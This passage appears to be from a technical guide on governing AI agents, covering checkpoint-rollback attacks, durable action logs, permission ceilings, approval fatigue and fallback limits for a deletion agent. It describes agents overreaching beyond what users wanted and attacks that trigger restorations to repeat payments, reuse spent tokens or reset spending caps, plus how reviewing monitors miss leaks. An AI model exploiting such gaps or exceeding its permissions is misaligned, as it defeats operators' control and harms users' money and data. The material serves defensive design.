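Attackers can also target recovery. Restoring a checkpoint returns an agent to an earlier state but doesn't undo what it has already done to the outside world. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. They found that researchers had concentrated more on accumulating and retrieving that information than on governing or recovering it.

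*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends $500 to Bob, then asks a service that Bob controls to confirm the receipt. Bob's service returns a faulty reply that crashes the agent, and the software restores the checkpoint from just before the payment. The agent has no record of having paid, so it pays again.

Banks and payment services usually catch repeated requests by their reference number. An ordinary program that retries a payment sends the same number again, but a language model rewrites the request and may generate a new number. The bank then treats the second payment as a separate transaction. Zheng and colleagues got a duplicate payment in all ten trials where they restored a checkpoint, and in none of the ten where they didn't. The bank was simulated, but they also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that guaranteed an outside action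 would happen exactly once.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also give it back a permission it has already used. Suppose a manager approves deleting Alice's data and the agent receives a single-use token. An employee lets the agent delete the data, then restores the agent to its state just after the approval. The agent again has the token and no record of using it, so the employee tells it to delete Bob's data. The attack worked in both trials where the server checked only that the token was genuine. When the server kept its own list of used tokens, it refused every attempt.

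A third kind of attack makes an agent apply an old test result to the wrong files. In an experiment in *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent removed malicious code from a project and scanned the cleaned files, which passed. Planted instructions then made the agent fail at a later step. When the user restored the files to an earlier checkpoint, the malicious code came back, but the passing scan of the cleaned files remained in the agent's conversation, and the agent released the infected version.

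Wu, Li and colleagues also looked for such problems in 1,735 ordinary runs across five frameworks. In 1,166 of them, a restoration left some important part of the agent's state inconsistent with the rest, although they counted as important anything that could change the outcome of the task. Only 40 runs involved an outside effect that the restored agent had no record of. Most of the tasks dealt with local files and databases, so this number would probably be higher for agents that send payments or emails.

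Changing the order of steps doesn't solve the problem. If the agent pays and then saves its progress, a crash between the two steps leads to a second payment. If it saves its progress first, the crash may leave it with a record of a payment it never made. Wu, Li and colleagues caused a failure between the two steps in 96 tasks. Acting first led to a repeated or missing action in 90 of them, and saving first did so in 93.

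### Keeping a record that no rollback changes

The remedy is to record the agent's outside effects where a restoration can't alter them. Zheng and colleagues propose a log of every irreversible action, which software consults after a restoration. If the agent tries to repeat a payment, the software returns the original result without paying again. If the agent tries something different, the software blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new line of work. They hadn't built this system. It would rely on a language model to judge whether two requests mean the same thing, and an attacker could try to exploit that judgment.

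Xu (2026) built and tested a log of this kind in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*. The software records an action before sending it, gives it a fixed identifier, and after a crash checks with the receiving system whether the action took effect. In 200 tests with crashes or repeated requests, no action happened twice, while each simpler design produced 117 repeats. Without the check, there were still no repeats, but in all 100 tests where the crash came just after the action, the software couldn't determine whether the action had happened.

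The identifier shouldn't come from the agent. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) reports a small trial in which a model chose identifiers for its own operations and gave new ones to operations it had already carried out. Deriving the identifier from the content of the request can instead block repetitions that the task needs, such as putting the same product in a shopping cart for a second order. The company could avoid both problems by using an identifier from its own records. For example, if it allows only one payment per invoice number, a reworded request won't pay the same invoice twice.

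Even a perfect record of past actions wouldn't prevent every harmful recovery. Trofimov and Novikov examined 143 cases in which an agent's program failed partway through after changing something. In 30 of them, the agent did harm by trying to continue. Twenty involved duplicates. In the other ten, the agent deleted something unrelated or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product, which a search for repeated actions wouldn't have caught. Nobody was attacking these agents, but anyone who can make an agent's programs fail can give it more chances to recover badly.

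The records that set an agent's limits need the same protection as the record of payments. Suppose the company's refund agent may pay out $2,000 a day, and the running total is in the customer database. The agent reaches $2,000 by noon. If staff then restore last night's backup to repair an unrelated mistake, the total returns to zero and the agent can refund another $2,000, though the first $2,000 has left the bank. An attacker who could trigger a restoration every few hours would get a new allowance each time. A restoration could also bring back a withdrawn approval or release a latch. Wu, Jia and colleagues guard against this by letting a rollback restore the agent's memory but not its counters.

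Keeping a separate record slows the system down. Xu's complete system handled about a seventh as many actions in a given time as the simplest design, which may be acceptable for payments but not for an agent making thousands of small changes. Attackers can also target the record itself. When Xu caused faults in writing the evidence, 75 of 100 actions were left unresolved because the software did not mark actions as finished without it. An attacker who filled the disk that holds a company's payment log could therefore delay its payments. Staff would then have to settle each payment by checking the bank statement, so they need access to the statement that doesn't depend on the agent or its log.

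## Which limits should stay fixed

The company that deletes obsolete customer records can let its agent's limit vary with the readings and still keep some bounds fixed. It can set a maximum that applies whatever the readings are, ban some actions permanently, and decide in advance what happens when a reading is missing. Each of these rules prevents some useful work.

### Ceilings

Zhang and Zhang, whose agents earn authority up to a ceiling that the user sets, write the rule as

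P = P_proposed ∩ B

where B is the set of effects the user has allowed and P is the agent's authority at the moment. Authority can shrink freely and can grow on evidence, but the agent never gets anything outside B. They prove that it can't then cause any protected effect outside B, under four conditions: every such effect passes through a monitor, the monitor never underestimates what an action will do, no agent passes on more authority than it has, and the agent can't alter the monitor.

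Suppose the company sets a ceiling of 5,000 deletions an hour. If someone tampered with the estimated error rate and the formula gave a limit of 50,000, the agent would still get only 5,000. But if backups had failed and looked healthy, even 5,000 would be far too many, and the ceiling would allow it. Zhang and Zhang point out that when an agent can produce the evidence that raises its own authority, the ceiling is the only guarantee left. The company should therefore set the ceiling low enough that it could tolerate the damage on a bad day, even if the agent then does less than it safely could on the best days.

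A person should also have to approve changes to the ceiling. *Governed Individuation* (2026) requires the operator's signature for any change that isn't purely a reduction. An update that removed permission to delete addresses but added permission to issue refunds would still need a signature.

### Fixing some settings and adapting others

In *Guardrailed Meta-Agent Loops*, Ma and Wu (2026) tested a similar division on a simulated agent that directs the training of a shirt-folding robot. A person fixes the goal, the permitted tasks, the computing budget, the success test and the release conditions. The software stores a fingerprint of these settings and checks it before every stage. The agent can adjust seven numerical training settings and a self-check, but only by choosing from a fixed list of changes. Ordinary code then supplies the number and keeps the result within a set range.

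The company could copy this by letting its backup monitor report only "healthy" or "failed" and storing the limits for each status where the monitor can't edit them. A faulty monitor could then select the wrong limit but couldn't create a new one.

The budget covers unfinished work as well as finished work. Before continuing, the software calculates how many more training steps it can afford:

⌊(budget − used − reserved for the test) / cost of a step⌋

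In some runs, the budget was 20 hours of processor time. Ma and Wu crashed the program after one step, which had used 1 hour, then restarted it with twice as many processors and steps twice as long. Each step then used 4 hours, and with 0.2 hours reserved for the test, the remaining 18.8 hours were enough for four more steps. The processor time used stayed within the budget at every recorded point in all 40 runs where the hardware changed, and in another 200 runs with budgets of various sizes.

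The agent's freedom to adapt was useful. The robot reached its target in all 50 runs where the agent could make changes after each round of training, and in none of the 50 where the agent could make no changes. Because Ma and Wu had calibrated the simulator so that these changes could succeed, the result doesn't show how much a real system would gain.

They also crashed the program at 24 points in each of ten runs. It recovered the right result all 240 times, but in 30 cases it repeated a request to its planning program. The repeated requests did no harm because the planner always gave the same answer. But a repeated payment would cost money, and a budget that counts only recorded spending could miss it.

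In L3M, an Amazon system for running agents, a person sets the first agent's permissions, and every agent created after that must stay within the permissions of the agent that created it (Eisenach, George and colleagues, *L3M*, 2026). If an agent asks to create a child with wider permissions, the system refuses the request instead of trimming it. The parent also lends the child part of its budget, which L3M counts in calls to the language model, and can't lend more than it has left. If the company applied this to deletions, an agent with a limit of 500 an hour could lend 200 to each of two helpers and keep 100, so the three together could never exceed 500 an hour.

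Eisenach and colleagues have computer-checked proofs for many of these rules. However, the proof about budgets covers only one round of lending, and a person can later give a child more authority than its parent has. The design is also less flexible, because a helper that discovers halfway through a job that it needs another permission can't get it from a parent that lacks it.

### Actions with no buffer

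Good readings don't justify allowing an action whose harm no buffer can absorb, such as disclosing a medical history. The company has to ban such actions or have a person approve each one. A new tool might also let the agent take such actions. Shajari's scheme handles this by denying every consequential action that the policy doesn't explicitly permit.

Claude Code's auto mode includes permanent bans that Anthropic calls hard denies. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of sending code or secrets to an outside service. The reviewing model should never approve this, and a user who wants to do it must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

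But a model enforces the ban, and models make mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports tests of an earlier version, in which the reviewing model missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. A ban is much harder to break if the agent has no credential for the forbidden action, though exceptions then take longer to arrange.

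Under its default settings, L3M always sends a tool call for review if its effects can't be undone and no permission has limited their reach in advance. Editing a file needs no review because the system saves the old version. A request to a website that a person has already approved also needs none, but this exemption is riskier because data can't be recalled once sent. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that approving a destination doesn't make every disclosure to it acceptable.

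They also measured how much worse an agent performs with only the tools that need no review. Given three attempts at each of 37 command-line tasks, it solved 27.0%, compared with 41.7% when it could also run shell commands without review. Claude Code solved 59.5% with its permission checks switched off, so some of the shortfall comes from L3M itself, which its developers hadn't yet tuned.

### What an approval is worth

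Human approval is a weaker safeguard for these actions than it seems, because people get tired of giving it. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's reviewing model blocked 89% of the same commands.

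Anthropic was promoting auto mode, and the testers had less to lose than most users because they weren't working on their own projects. But real users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which suggests that many don't read them closely. The same users reject 39% of Claude's plans, so they seem to pay attention when a decision is rarer and easier to understand. If the company's staff approved every deletion at 125 an hour, they would get through 50 prompts in 24 minutes.

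*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who relied on approval prompts accepted 40.3% of the overreaching actions they saw. Some people stop reviewing actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 80 of 290 user reports to automatic approval, including a mode that allows everything without asking.

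Fixed rules aren't necessarily better, because a permanent ban depends on someone thinking of the right thing to ban. In the first group of participants in the overreach experiment, those who wrote permission rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who answered prompts. Only 16 people in that group wrote rules, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

A long run of approvals is also a poor reason to give an agent more autonomy. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. Their approvals may have reflected habit or fatigue more than growing trust.

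*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire. It finds that sending them more actions can make the system less safe, and that safety is highest when they review only some of the actions. This finding comes from a calculation rather than a study of people, but it fits Anthropic's results. The company should save its staff's attention for actions that no buffer covers.

L3M saves people's attention by having the agent and a reviewing model argue first. A person decides only if the two still disagree, which happened in 2.4% of reviewed calls in Eisenach and colleagues' tests. The tests used preset answers in place of a person, so they don't show how well people would decide. The reviews increased the number of model calls by about 85%.

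### Tightening quickly and loosening slowly

A mistaken restriction usually does less harm than a mistaken permission. *ARC-2* (2026) therefore proposes that software reduce an AI system's permissions automatically when there is enough evidence of drift, but that a person confirm any increase. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) has a similar rule for organisations. Either of two officials can lower a ceiling or withdraw a permission at once and notify others afterwards, but both must sign before a ceiling is raised.

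The AAM/5C model justifies this on the grounds that refusing an action creates no new security risk. Even if that is true, a refusal can do harm, for example by stopping a trading agent from selling what it holds. The model does at least track how restrictions affect the service's availability.

Loosening limits slowly has drawbacks even when nothing goes wrong. If getting two signatures takes an extra working day after each backup failure, the company's agent spends that day at the lower limit, which costs about $720. If the backup monitor keeps switching between "healthy" and "failed", the two officials will have to sign so often that they may stop checking.

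A rule that tightens quickly can also miss a slow decline. In *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) simulated a rule that scores an agent on trust, stability and risk and assigns it one of six levels of authority. The rule lowers the agent's level immediately if the score falls by more than 0.10 in one interval, but raises it by a level only after three good scores in a row. They compared this with a symmetric rule that requires three observations to raise or lower the level.

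When conditions worsened suddenly, the fast rule responded in the same interval and the symmetric rule two intervals later. Over the 20 intervals of poor conditions, the agent had too much authority for 0.8 intervals on average under the fast rule and 9.8 under the symmetric one. But when the same decline was spread over 5 to 20 intervals, the fast rule hardly ever responded, because no single drop was large enough to trigger it. The agent then had too much authority for 15.9 to 18.9 of the 20 intervals, compared with about 10 under the symmetric rule.

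The scores were artificial and involved no real agent, but the flaw follows from the rule. A company that tightened its limit only after a sudden loss of capacity wouldn't react if its repair staff left one at a time. It should base the limit on its current capacity. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a trigger of this kind but haven't tested it.

### Restrictions that accumulate

Limits that only tighten can eventually stop all useful work. A risk score that never falls can do this, and so can a common method of protecting confidential data, in which software labels data as sensitive and gives the same label to anything an agent produces after reading it. An agent that reads one medical note in the morning might be unable to email any customer that afternoon.

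Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how such labels spread through groups of agents. Labels spread less when agents were connected directly, because data then passed through fewer of them. Giving all the sensitive tools to the same few agents also reduced the spread. But labels still spread in even the best arrangement, and the researchers conclude that a system also needs a safe way to remove labels.

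*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) offers two solutions that leave the agent's general restrictions in place. An authorised reviewer can approve one exact call, and the approval expires with that call. Alternatively, a temporary copy of the agent can read the sensitive material and return only an answer from a fixed set, such as "yes" or "no". Only the copy takes on the new restriction, though it could still return the wrong answer if it follows instructions planted in the material. In 1,320 test runs with these protections, no attack succeeded, and the agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of their tasks.

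Whenever staff or software lower the company's deletion limit, they should record which check will allow it to be raised again and who is responsible for that check. Otherwise, the lower limit may stay in force long after the backups recover.

### When a reading is missing

The company needs a safe fallback limit for when the monitor stops reporting. L3M similarly treats a call as dangerous if the reviewing model can't be reached, and rejects the call by default if the disagreement is still unresolved and no person is present. Kravchenko and colleagues' software also refuses an action when the decision depends on how sensitive some data is and the software can't determine that.

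Claude Code's fallback is weaker. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it asks the user to approve actions by hand. According to Anthropic's figures, people catch far fewer dangerous commands than the reviewing model does, especially late in a session. A user might still notice something odd and stop the agent. If no user is available, the program ends, which is safer as long as half-finished work does no harm.

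The fallback limit also has to be safe in the worst state, because whatever stopped the monitor may have damaged other things. A power failure, for example, could stop the backups and keep the repair staff busy. The company's fallback should be no more than about 42 deletions an hour, the safe limit over a public holiday, rather than the more obvious 125. For actions with no buffer, the fallback is zero.

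### A limit that survives one false reading

The company can work out which states are possible if at most one reading is false, then use the lowest of their safe limits. This is similar to the N-1 criterion, which requires a power grid to withstand the loss of any one component.

One of the company's readings shows whether the backups are healthy, and the other shows whether staffing is at its weekday or weekend level. When they show healthy backups and weekday staffing, the safe limit is 5,000 deletions an hour if both are right, 1,250 if only the staffing reading is wrong, and 500 if only the backup reading is wrong. The company therefore allows 500. For the other three combinations of readings, the backups may have failed while staffing is at its weekend level, so the limit is 125.

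| | Fixed limit | One false reading | Fully varying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy backups, weekday | 125 an hour | 500 an hour | 5,000 an hour |
| Healthy backups, weekend | 125 an hour | 125 an hour | 1,250 an hour |
| Failed backups, weekday | 125 an hour | 125 an hour | 500 an hour |
| Failed backups, weekend | 125 an hour | 125 an hour | 125 an hour |
| Deletions in a healthy week | 7,000 | 22,000 | 220,000 |
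| Records lost if a weekday backup reading is falsely healthy | Almost none | About 1 | About 90 |

The weekly totals assume the agent works eight hours a day, seven days a week. At 500 deletions an hour with failed backups, there are ten undiscovered errors on average, exactly as many as staff can rebuild. The number is sometimes higher by chance, so the company should expect to lose about one record.

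The one-false-reading rule allows three times as much work as the fixed limit, but only a tenth as much as the fully varying one. At 2 cents per deletion, the company gives up about $4,000 a week by using the rule instead of the fully varying limit. A false backup reading would cost about $45,000 under the varying limit, so if false readings are accidental, the rule saves money only if they happen more than about once every 11 weeks. A company with good checks would do better on average with the varying limit. The rule makes more sense if an attacker might choose when a false reading happens, or if the company couldn't survive one such loss.

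The calendar rule, with 500 deletions an hour on weekdays and 125 at weekends, would do nearly as well without a backup monitor. The agent would also make 22,000 deletions in a healthy week. Under the one-false-reading rule, the monitor serves only to lower the weekday limit to 125 when the backups have failed, in case the staff are away too.

More readings would allow a higher limit. If two separate monitors both show healthy backups and at most one reading is false, the backups must be healthy. Only the staffing reading could then be wrong, so the limit rises to 1,250. With two separate staffing readings as well, it rises to 5,000.

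This works only if no single fault or intruder can falsify two readings. If the backup status and the staff calendar are on the same server, the company has to count them as one reading. The rule then gives 125 in every state, the same as the fixed limit.

The rule is also based on an assumed error rate of one deletion in a hundred. The company would still have to cap recent deletions at the number staff can restore, in case the agent misreads every record.
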